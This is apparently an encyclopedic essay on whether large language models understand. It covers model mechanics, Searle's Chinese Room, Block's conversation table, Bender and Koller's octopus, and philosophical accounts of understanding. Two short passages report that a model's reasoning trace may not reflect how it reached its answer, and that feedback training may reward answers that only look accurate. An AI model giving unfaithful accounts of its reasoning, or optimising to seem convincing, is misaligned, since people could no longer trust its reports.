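# Do Large Language Models Understand? Consistency, Explanation and Degrees of Understanding

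## What it means to ask whether a language model understands

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. It learns to predict the next piece of text, and its makers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists still disagree about whether these systems understand anything, even though the models have improved. A model can work out, for instance, that someone who praises a colleague only for being "always on time" probably thinks little of that colleague. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the field "remains deeply divided" on whether a model that draws this inference understands the remark.

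Some of the disagreement is over facts about the models, but much of it is over what "understand" means and what exactly is supposed to be doing the understanding. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement and still reach opposite conclusions.

Whether a language model understands matters in practice. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a doctor who gives a model a perplexing case and gets back an intriguing diagnosis. To decide how far to trust it, she needs to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are related or is only parroting medical language. A general answer about language models would not help her, because they produce both good and bad outputs and she needs to tell which is which.

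### How a language model produces text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) mention a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a list of numbers, and these lists pass through many layers of arithmetic. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, each layer adjusts a token's numbers based on the other tokens. The numbers for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. At the end, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text, with one round for each token in the answer.

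In symbols, the probability of a whole text x₁, x₂, …, x_T is a product of such steps:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Engineers used to estimate these probabilities by counting how often words followed one another, which is practical only for short sequences. Schüle (2024) calculates in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ possible ten-word sequences. Counting models therefore used only about the previous three words. A neural network instead learns a function that gives probabilities even for sequences nobody has ever written.

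The network's adjustable numbers, called weights, start out random. During pretraining, the network predicts the next token in a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats over trillions of words. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the resulting model is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. Developers therefore add a second stage of training, first on sample requests with good replies and then on human rankings of the model's own replies. After that, the weights stay fixed while people use the model.

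The goal a system was trained to meet does not fully describe what the system does to meet it. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and so cannot reason or understand. This inference also leaves out the second stage of training. Predicting the next line of a correct proof might require very little or a great deal, depending on how the network does it. A language model is also not literally a look-up table, a stored list that pairs inputs with outputs. Models memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. This rules out only the crudest kind of copying. A sceptic can still hold that a model succeeds where a problem resembles its training examples and fails elsewhere, and that claim has to be tested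 because the description of the training doesn't settle it.

The most advanced models are also trained to write out a series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. They generate the trace token by token, in the same loop that produces the answer. Each token becomes input to the next pass through the layers, so a calculation too long for one pass can be spread over many. Such models do better on reasoning tasks. But the trace may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, even though it reads like one. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the logical validity of the trace had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was correct, and others in which models did better after training on traces that made no sense.

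### Which system, and understanding of what?

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) frame the question as "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the target, the thing S is supposed to understand. The question has no definite content until someone specifies both.

S can be a type of system, as when someone asks whether language models understand language. A "no" then has to cover every model of that type, including ones nobody has trained yet, which is a lot to claim from tests on a few. S can also be one trained model with its weights frozen, or that model with resources to use as it works, such as a search engine or a person who prompts it step by step. Or S can be the model and the person together, in which case neither has to have the understanding on its own. People already use "understand" this way when they ask whether the scientific community understands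 consciousness, without meaning any particular scientist.

Test results depend on which system is being tested. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, cites GeneGPT, a language model with access to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of questions about genes, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. If someone concludes from this that "the AI" understands genomics, it is unclear whether they mean the network alone or the network plus a database. Some commercial products add to the ambiguity by passing each query to one of several models under a single name. The philosopher David Chalmers proposes another candidate in a lecture at Lehigh University, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. On his view, a user talks to a virtual entity that belongs to one thread of conversation, rather than to the abstract model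 or the hardware.

T needs the same care. Understanding a language means being competent with its words and their meanings. This is still broad, so Schüle narrows it to the meanings of single words and sentences to make it tractable. Understanding why concerns the reason or cause of a particular fact, and someone who is mistaken about the cause lacks it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, a man who blames an arsonist for a fire started by faulty wiring does not understand why his house burned down. Objectual understanding covers a whole subject matter, such as chess or the US Civil War, whose parts depend on one another. It tolerates some error, so a historian who has a few dates wrong still understands the war.

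A person can have one of these kinds of understanding without another, so there is no reason to expect a machine to have them all together. Someone can know what every word means in "the wiring was faulty, so the house burned down" and have no idea how a bad wire starts a fire. They have memorised a correct explanation but lack the rest of what understanding requires, which philosophers call grasp. It is hard to say what grasp consists in.

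### Two programs that predict a fall

Chen and colleagues bring out the difficulty with two imaginary programs. Each takes a number of seconds and returns the distance that an object falls in that time. The program LOOK-UP holds a finite table of actual observations and returns the matching entry. The program EQUATION computes

d = ½gt²

where t is the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. That gives 4.9 metres after one second, 19.6 after two and 44.1 after three. On a certain test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula leaves out air resistance, which the observations in the table include.

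Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who accept all of these facts but disagree about which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP, on the view that understanding consists at least partly in performance. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because its internal structure captures something about why the distances are what they are. Running the same test again would not settle their disagreement.

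Dr Decode holds a model-based account, according to which understanding is having the right internal representations or processes. EQUATION represents the relation between time and distance, in which doubling the time quadruples the distance. LOOK-UP stores numbers from which a person could work out that relation, but nothing in the program represents it.

Dr Benchmark holds an ability-based account, on which understanding consists in what a system can do. This account need not favour LOOK-UP. LOOK-UP can't give the distance after 2.37 seconds, a time missing from its table, but EQUATION can. If LOOK-UP can answer only from its entries, then at least 83% of the test's questions must have been about times in the table, so its lead reflects the choice of questions as much as the program's ability. An ability theorist who cares about new cases can therefore side with EQUATION too. The two accounts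 would still disagree about a table so large that it matched the formula on every question anyone could ask. John Searle's Chinese Room, the best-known thought experiment in this area, also describes a system that gives good answers by a suspect process.

EQUATION's formula is strictly false for objects falling in air, but the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that a representation can give understanding without being exactly true. In her example, reported by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the simple rule for objects falling in a vacuum gives people more understanding for most purposes than the much more complicated truth. That seems right about people, who also know that the rule is a simplification. EQUATION does not represent that fact, and it returns 44.1 metres for both a feather and a cannonball.

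Both accounts have problems. A model-based account has to specify which internal properties count as understanding, and it has to deal with properties that don't lead to correct use. If a man's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but he misapplied the law whenever it came up, few people would say he understood it. An ability-based account has to justify inferring a general ability from a finite set of answers. EQUATION's good results in a vacuum could show an understanding of falling objects, or only of medium-sized objects in a vacuum. More tests would narrow the possibilities but never leave only one.

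Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, described a similar real case in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025). He and his colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan, and it gave accurate routes 99% of the time. When they tried to reconstruct the map that its answers implied, they found invented roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonal paths through the grid. This model would satisfy Dr Benchmark but not Dr Decode. But the researchers inferred the bad map from the model's outputs, so their evidence against its internal picture of the city also came from its performance.

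### What else understanding might take, and what merely indicates it

Chen and colleagues list two further requirements that either account could include. The first is the right causal history, meaning that a system understands strawberries only if its representations or abilities trace back, in an appropriate way, to actual strawberries. Some philosophers think language models meet this requirement indirectly, through the people who wrote the training text. Others think a system needs senses or an intention to communicate. The requirement supports the case that LOOK-UP understands something if its entries are real measurements, though it may understand only how certain objects fell on certain occasions.

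Philosophers disagree, even about people, over whether understanding depends on how it was acquired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes Jonathan Kvanvig's case of a reader with dyslexia whose history book about the Comanche is full of errors, but who happens to misread every error as a truth. Kvanvig holds that the reader can come to understand the subject. His critics find it implausible that anyone could understand the world through such luck.

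The other possible requirement is conscious experience. It is most appealing when the thing to be understood is a feeling. A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that the daughter hasn't felt it, even if she knows the word. The requirement is much less appealing for understanding how objects fall, and Chen and colleagues concede that it offers no ready way to tell EQUATION from LOOK-UP. The *feeling* of having understood is also a poor guide, since a conspiracy theory can produce it. Lin distinguishes two kinds of understanding. Functional understanding is roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and current models have a substantial amount of it in bounded domains. Human-like understanding involves a body and experience, and current models lack it. Functional understanding is probably enough for the doctor with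 the puzzling diagnosis, but it may not be enough for a patient who wants a therapist to understand grief.

Chen and colleagues regard it as crucial to distinguish what constitutes understanding from what is only evidence of it. A high temperature, for example, is evidence of an infection but not the infection itself. On a model-based account, a test score is likewise only evidence of the right internal structure, and it may mislead. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in performance, although any one test is still only a sample of it. Chen and colleagues recommend fixing S, T and the account of understanding before looking at the evidence, and then narrowing the claim until the evidence supports it.

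Skipping this step is especially risky with machines. A high mark on the bar exam is good evidence that a law graduate understands the law because, in people, the mark tends to go with relevant knowledge, experience and skill. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored in the top 10%, but nobody had established that the same things go together in a language model. The doctor in Queloz and Beckmann's example faces a similar problem, since two models can both score 95% on a test of diagnosis even if one of them relies on superficial cues. She could instead look at how a model did on past cases like her patient's, but which cases are alike depends on what is causing the illness, which is what she was asking the model to find out.

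### Three requirements and a question of degree

People who say that language models do or don't understand tend to appeal to a few more specific requirements. The example of the falling object shows why each requirement is attractive and why none is obviously enough.

A system is consistent if its answers to reworded and logically related questions can all be true together. If it gives 19.6 metres as the distance an object falls in two seconds, it should not give three seconds as the time an object takes to fall 19.6 metres. A table of careful measurements is also consistent but doesn't understand anything, so consistency isn't sufficient for understanding. It is less clear whether consistency is necessary, because people often contradict themselves.

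EQUATION fails the requirement of being able to explain, because it returns a number and cannot give a reason for it. A language model can produce the textbook account of gravity on request, but it is unclear whether it grasps any of what it says. Explaining a subject also differs from self-explanation, which is a system's account of how it reached its own answer. A self-explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer, so a system can explain gravity correctly and still give an unfaithful account of how it reached that explanation.

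Sensitivity to relevant features means changing the answer when something it depends on changes, and keeping it when only irrelevant details change. The calculated distance a stone falls should change if the time doubles, but not if the stone is painted red. EQUATION gets both cases right. It ignores air resistance, though, which has little effect on a stone over a short drop but a large effect on a feather.

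The feather example raises the question of whether understanding comes in degrees. People say that one student understands physics better than another, which suggests that it does, and Chen and colleagues allow for deeper and shallower understanding on each of their accounts. But people also say "she understands it" without qualification, as if there were a threshold for understanding. One could say that EQUATION partly understands how objects fall. One could equally treat the question of degree as a choice of T, and say that EQUATION fully understands how objects fall in a vacuum, if it understands anything, and does not understand at all how they fall in air.

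## Thought experiments about machines that only seem to understand

LOOK-UP and EQUATION each do one small job, so denying that they understand anything matters little. Three better-known thought experiments describe systems that converse well but, according to their inventors, lack understanding or intelligence. Each assumes that its system works in a particular way, and current language models do not quite work in any of these ways.

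### Searle's Chinese Room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story never says whether he ate it, but a program with stored information about restaurants could answer that he did not. Some researchers held that such a program literally understands the story. Searle (1980) called this view "strong AI" and tried to refute it in *Minds, brains, and programs*.

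Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols to one another by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, he is receiving a story and questions about it, and returning answers. He also answers questions about stories in English. To the people outside, his answers in both languages look as good as a native speaker's, but he understands only the English.

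The argument runs as follows:

1. The man in the room does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. The man understands no Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese, and a computer that has nothing beyond the program doesn't understand Chinese either.

Searle intends the argument to cover every possible program, because he thinks a person could follow any set of formal rules without understanding what the symbols mean. He accepts that machines can think, since he counts the brain as a machine. In his view, understanding depends on the brain's causal powers, much as photosynthesis depends on a plant's chemistry. He thinks a simulation of the brain lacks those powers, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated calculation does give a real answer, and Searle and his critics disagree about whether understanding is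 more like rain or arithmetic.

### Degrees of understanding, and zero

Before turning to his critics' replies, Searle addresses their objection that understanding comes in many degrees and kinds, and that whether someone understands something is sometimes a matter for decision rather than a plain fact. He grants this. He understands stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. But he says his argument needs only clear cases where understanding is present and clear cases where it is absent. His car and his adding machine are clear cases of absence. He considers the programmed computer another, with "zero" understanding rather than the partial understanding he has of German.

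Searle's argument concerns whether a program gives a computer any understanding, so ranking models from worse to better doesn't bear on it. He would reject the suggestion that Schank's program understood restaurants a little and that a modern language model, which can discuss almost anything, understands much more. For Searle, better answers make no difference, because he has already supposed that the answers from the room are perfect. He knows French and German to different degrees, but in both he knows what at least some of the words mean. He thinks the computer doesn't know what any of its symbols mean.

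However, Searle gives no separate reason in this passage for putting the computer's understanding at zero. If whether something understands is sometimes a matter for decision, as he allows, the computer might be one of those cases. He needs the Chinese room to show that it isn't. The room makes clear that the man understands no Chinese, but Searle's critics dispute whether the man's understanding is the right thing to ask about.

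### The systems reply

The reply Searle heard at Berkeley is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. On this view, Searle has picked the wrong S in the question "Does S understand T?" He answers that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. Everything in the system would then be in the man, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

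That answer needs a further step, from "the man does not understand" to "nothing in the man understands". A defender of the systems reply can say that the man now contains two systems that have little to do with each other. He says no if asked in English whether he understands Chinese, but if he is asked in written Chinese, the rules produce a yes, because that is what a native speaker would write. Searle replies that the two systems are not at all alike. The English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that the only reason to credit the Chinese system with understanding is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is what he is disputing.

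Searle is right that good answers don't prove that a second system understands. But when he describes what the Chinese system knows, he is describing what the man knows about the symbols, which nobody had questioned. Having the man memorise the rulebook therefore doesn't seem to settle whether a second system understands.

There is also some reason to distrust the intuition itself. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, reports the philosopher William Lycan's objection to a similar example. Someone the size of a molecule, standing inside a person's brain, would see molecules bouncing about and might find it absurd that this activity could amount to anyone's experience. Block thinks an example with a single operator, like Searle's, avoids the problem of noticing the parts but missing the whole, but he still takes Lycan's point to show how easily such intuitions shift.

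Other critics proposed changing the program. Some at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the man as more Chinese symbols. Others suggested a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responded by imagining the man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and concluded that this would produce no understanding either.

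### Putting a language model in the room

Kim's *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, which divides understanding into several dimensions, argues that Searle's Chinese room is persuasive because of two assumptions about how it works. The first is that somebody wrote the rules in advance and the symbols have no relations to one another beyond those the rules state, so "mountain" and "river" are just two shapes. The second is that the system has no access to what it is processing, so the man can't tell a question about emotions from one about geography. Both were fair descriptions of AI in 1980. In a language model, however, training sets the weights and gives related words related representations, and Kim cites evidence that some models' reports about their internal states depend on those states. Kim concludes only that Searle's central assumption now needs a separate defence, not that Searle was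 wrong.

Suppose the man does a language model's arithmetic instead. His rulebook is now a list of weights, with instructions to multiply and add. At one multiplication a second, a model with 100 billion weights would take him more than 3,000 years per token. He would learn no Chinese, so the second premise still holds, and Searle said that it makes no difference which formal principles the program uses. But the man's ignorance is less informative here, because whatever the model has learned about mountains and rivers is spread across billions of numbers, and someone multiplying them one at a time would not notice it even if it amounted to understanding. The room still shows that a person can carry out a program without gaining the understanding the program is supposed to have, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that nothing else in the room understands.

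### Block's table of conversations

Ned Block uses a simpler machine than Searle's to make a narrower point. He wants to refute the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, which is an ability-based account applied to conversation. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever.

Block imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so much in an hour. A user types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The user types C, and the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth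 sentence. It can continue this way for the whole hour.

Block's premises are that this machine can reply sensibly to anything and that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If both are true, the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether a system is intelligent must depend partly on how it produces its replies. To support the second premise, Block describes a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does well by copying each one's moves against the other. The table's clever remarks likewise come from its programmers. Block adds in a note that a table produced by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. He admits that he can't say exactly what richer processing is needed for intelligence.

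The argument also applies to understanding, since a machine that doesn't think presumably doesn't understand either. But it does not lead to Searle's conclusion. Block rules out one way of producing replies but allows others, including those of Martians whose minds work quite differently from human ones. He says explicitly that some systems in which a person shuffles symbols would be intelligent, provided the causal relations among their internal states match those among ours.

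Nobody could build the table. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. With about 100 sentences in an hour, the number of conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, works out how long a conversation a table could cover. He assumes 200 words a minute and 5 bits of information per word, or about 16.7 bits a second. The number of possible conversations therefore doubles 16.7 times every second, and a store of N bits can cover at most

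t = log₂ N / 16.7 seconds.

Suppose the store fills the universe and holds one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres on a side. N is about 5 × 10¹⁸³, and t is about 37 seconds. The limit falls to 27 seconds if signals must cross the store in time for a reply, and to 18 under a stricter physical limit on storage. A universe ten times as wide would add only about half a second to the 37-second limit. At a more ordinary density of one terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit for a sphere a mile in radius would be less than six seconds.

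Shieber concludes that the table is no objection to treating success in a conversation test as sufficient for attributing intelligence. Block had already answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Both can be right, because Block shows that sensible replies are not the same thing as intelligence, and Shieber shows that in practice a system that talks sensibly for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. The method it uses might still be unimpressive. Block suggests, for example, combining a smaller table with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1966 program that posed as a psychiatrist by picking out keywords such as "father".

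A language model is not such a table, so Block's verdict that the table has the intelligence of a toaster does not directly apply to it. One of the programmers thought of any pun the table prints, whereas a language model may print a pun that nobody thought of, or one very like a pun somebody has already written. Block's argument gives a reason to find out which, and more generally to look at how the model produces its answers.

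### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for "natural language understanding"), ask whether a system could learn meaning from text alone. They use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of things that speakers intend to communicate. M contains the pairs that match an expression in E with what a speaker intends to communicate by it. To understand an expression is to recover what the speaker intended.

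In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus can only repeat a phrase B often used, "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

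Their argument has this form:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A system trained only on form gets no adequate information about what lies outside language.
3. So such a system cannot learn meaning, however much form it receives.

Bender and Koller think the small talk succeeded only because A assumed that whoever sent the messages meant something by them.

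Searle and Block stipulate that their machines answer perfectly. Bender and Koller instead predict that a system trained only on form will eventually make mistakes that reveal its lack of understanding, so their argument is easier to test. They gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and one of its suggestions was to strap the sticks to your chest and run away. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", a task they thought was beyond any pure language model. Millière and Buckner report that models now solve competition-level mathematics problems that require step-by-step proofs. These models have had a second stage of training, so they are not pure language models in Bender and Koller's sense. Still, GPT-2's mistakes now look more like those of an early model than signs of a permanent limit.

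The second premise is also harder to apply to real training text than to the octopus's telegrams. Bender and Koller imagine a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program run, and then has to run one. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Ordinary text contains similar material, such as worked sums and reports of what happened when somebody tried something. The argument does not cover models that also learn from images, since Bender and Koller accept that such data could supply some of the missing connection.

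They are less accommodating about translation. They say that a system that learned to translate accurately from separate collections of text in two languages would seem to contradict their conclusion, but then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. If they can treat every success that way, their prediction of failure is no longer much of a test of their conclusion.

### Meaning as a word's role among other words

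Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise as Bender and Koller use it. "Justice" has no object that anyone could point to, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one, yet both are meaningful. Even "postage stamp" doesn't get its meaning from a collection of objects. People would recognise stamps made of clear glass, or pheromones that intelligent ants used as stamps, without having thought of either before, because they know roughly that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mainly in how its concept relates to other concepts. Text carries a lot of information about these relations because people who have the concepts wrote it, just as the moon's movements carry information about gravity.

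On Piantadosi and Hill's view, the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", including what a coconut looks like, but it has other parts. They compare it to people who didn't yet know that water is H₂O. Those people's concept of water grew richer when they found out, but it already had meaning. This directly challenges Searle, who thinks that knowing which squiggle follows which contributes nothing to knowing what a squiggle means. Piantadosi and Hill think that enough relations of the right kind among symbols make up most of meaning.

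Their theory has well-known difficulties. If a concept's meaning depends on its place in the whole network of concepts, changing one concept could change them all. Millière and Buckner also note that Block's own version of the theory required concepts to link perception with action, which a model that handles only text does not straightforwardly do. Nor is a statistical association enough for an inference, since "salt" often appears near "pepper" but neither implies the other. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects applying the theory to models even for the word "and". This should be the easiest case, because "and" refers to nothing and many philosophers explain its meaning entirely through rules of inference.

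### Borrowed reference

Words may also connect to the world without each speaker making the connection. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sets out Saul Kripke's theory of names, according to which "Paris" is about Paris because of the history of the name's use, and nobody could discover this by examining only the speaker. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of the mathematician Peano, whom people today can refer to without ever having perceived him. They can do so even if most of what they believe about him is false. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this to language models. The training text has a history that leads back to people and things, and that may be enough for the model's words to refer to them. By the same reasoning, the octopus's "coconut" could refer to coconuts, since the octopus got the word from A and B.

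Kripke also required a speaker to intend to use a name for the same thing as the person they learned it from, and it is unclear whether language models intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe two responses. Koch argues that a model's design can replace this intention by keeping its use of words in line with past use, and Pepp argues that borrowing a name needs no intention. Lederman and Mahowald go further in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). They argue that even a program that copies single words at random from existing texts produces meaningful words, though the strings it makes are like sand dunes blown by the wind into the shape of a sentence.

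If that is all reference takes, it falls far short of understanding. Block's table would also refer to things, because people wrote its entries. Borg, whose view Millière and Buckner also report, holds that a model's outputs have real semantic content, inherited from the linguistic community, but that the model lacks the "original intentionality" that conscious understanding requires. This is a good answer to the claim that the outputs mean nothing, but the octopus can refer to coconuts and still be unable to help anyone build a catapult.

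### Internal states about the world

Mollo and Millière ask whether the states inside a model can be about the world, which is closer to the question of understanding. On Millière and Buckner's account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. If a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to a bee, we need a reason to call its response to the bee a mistake. The usual answer is that the state has the *function* of detecting flies, because evolution selected it for that. Training plays the role of evolution in a neural network.

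Pretraining selects internal states that help predict text, which doesn't obviously give them functions that concern anything else. But in the second stage of training, people prefer factually accurate answers, and Mollo and Millière argue that this selects states partly for how well they match the world. If they are right, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent things outside language. The octopus never had this kind of training. If it had sent A thousands of catapult designs and A had reported which ones threw a coconut, real coconuts would have influenced what the octopus learned, even though it never saw one.

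The strength of this reply depends on what the human judges reward. They may often prefer an answer that merely looks accurate, and training would then favour states that help the model to sound convincing. Representing something is also not enough for understanding it, since on this account a frog represents flies without understanding them. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Pavlick thinks the way forward is to study models' internal representations and see whether they have the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide. On Searle's view, such a test could not show that a model understands, because no formal structure is sufficient for understanding.

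## Philosophers' arguments about what understanding requires

Searle and his critics argue about whether a machine could understand anything. Philosophers of knowledge and of science usually start instead from people, who understand some things and not others, and ask what makes the difference. Most of them were not thinking about language models, but their work contains the main reasons for expecting a system that understands something to explain it, to be consistent about it and to respond to the features that matter. It also includes cases of people who seem to understand without doing one of these things, or to do one of them without understanding.

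### Six abilities and a house fire

Sullivan (2018), in *Understanding: not know-how*, adapts a case from Duncan Pritchard in which a man comes home to find his house in flames. The fire marshal tells him that old nine-volt batteries sparked and set their cardboard box alight, and that tape across the tops would have prevented it. The man remembers feeling a jolt when he put his tongue on such a battery as a boy, and he sees how the fire started. He tells his young daughter only that the house burned down because old batteries caught fire. Most philosophers judge that she now knows what caused the fire but doesn't understand why it happened. As far as she can tell, the house was always full of batteries and none of them ever burned anything.

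Alison Hills (2016) accounts for the difference with a list of abilities, which Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, gives in full. Someone who understands why something happened has the correct belief about its cause and, in the right circumstances, can do six things. The father can do all of them:

1. *Follow someone else's explanation.* He follows the marshal's.
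2. *Explain it in their own words.* He can tell a neighbour how the batteries set fire to the box.
3. *Infer the effect from the cause.* If he hears that loose nine-volt batteries sparked in a cardboard box, he can conclude that there was probably a fire.
4. *Infer a similar effect from a similar cause.* He can see that spare batteries lying among paper clips in a desk drawer might start a fire there.
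5. *Give the cause when told the effect.* Asked why the house burned down, he names the batteries.
6. *Give a similar cause when told a similar effect.* Shown a scorched drawer with batteries and paper clips in it, he can say what probably happened.

Hills allows that people have these abilities to different degrees, and that some cases may require others. The daughter has the first, the fifth and a little of the second. She mainly lacks the fourth and sixth, which concern cases nobody has told her about. Hills's account covers more than explaining, because the fourth ability is a form of sensitivity to relevant features. The program EQUATION, which computes how far an object falls, has something like the third and fourth abilities and none of the others.

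### Whether understanding is more than knowledge

Many philosophers compare these abilities to practical know-how, such as making a vase on a potter's wheel, which nobody learns just by watching videos. Sullivan accepts that understanding takes abilities but argues that people use the same kind in knowing ordinary facts. Following an explanation means comprehending sentences, and giving one means answering a question, which even the daughter can do up to a point. If her father adds that nine-volt batteries are made differently from the ones in the TV remote and sometimes spark, she can tell a friend this, but she can't explain why the different design causes sparks. Inferring an effect from a cause is a judgement, like a detective's judgement that a source is trustworthy. Sullivan also thinks that anyone who really knows that the nine-volt batteries started the fire could work out that AA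 batteries would not have.

Morita disagrees, especially about the last two points. Alice reads in a reliable chemistry textbook that the ammonia molecule is polar, meaning that its electric charge is unevenly spread, because it is shaped like a pyramid. She has good reasons to trust the book, so she knows that the shape is the cause. But being a good judge of textbooks doesn't enable her to work out from the bent shape of the water molecule that water is polar too. If she can work that out, she understands why ammonia is polar. Otherwise, she only knows why. Morita argues that people have to *use* abilities to gain knowledge, whereas understanding consists in the abilities they end up with.

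Morita's example is convincing, but much of Sullivan's position is compatible with it. Morita allows that Alice's ability to judge books and the ability she lacks, to reason about molecules, might be of the same general kind, and Sullivan's main claim is about kinds. If Sullivan is right, a language model's lack of hands doesn't prevent it from understanding why something happened. Morita's example suggests how to test whether it does, but the question would have to be about a molecule that the training text doesn't discuss, because most chemistry textbooks say that water is polar.

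Alice is also like a language model in that she has only what other people wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Myles Burnyeat's view that understanding does not pass from speaker to hearer as knowledge does. Someone who hears from a reliable source that the next train arrives at 4:15 knows it, but students can hear a perfect account of type 2 diabetes and still not understand the disease. Hills can explain this, because abilities in general are hard to pass on. Stephen Grimm points to easier cases. If a friend arrives late and says "traffic", you understand at once why she is late, because you already know how traffic delays people. Text can apparently convey understanding to a reader who already knows enough, but a neural network starts with random weights, so this doesn't explain how it could begin to understand anything.

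### Having an explanation and grasping it

A rival group of theories starts from explanations rather than abilities. In 2013, Michael Strevens proposed what he calls the simple view, that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, holds that people understand better as they grasp more of the correct explanations and more of the relations between them. On his definition, q correctly explains p only if p is at least approximately true, q meets the standards of the field and the requirements of any reasonable view of what exists, and q makes a difference to p. For example, the short wavelength of blue light helps to explain why the sky is blue, because with a longer wavelength the sky would have been a different colour.

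It is hard to say what grasping an explanation adds to knowing it. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) describes a biology student who is learning to predict how fast gene variants disappear from a group of animals. The usual models assume that any animal is equally likely to mate with any other. Real animals often mate with their neighbours, so biologists correct the model by entering a number smaller than the actual population, called the effective population. The student learns by rote which of several formulas for this number to use when. He can build the right model for any straightforward case, and he knows it is right because he had a competent teacher. He therefore knows a correct explanation, but he still understands rather little, because he has no idea why the formulas work or why anyone would enter a false population size.

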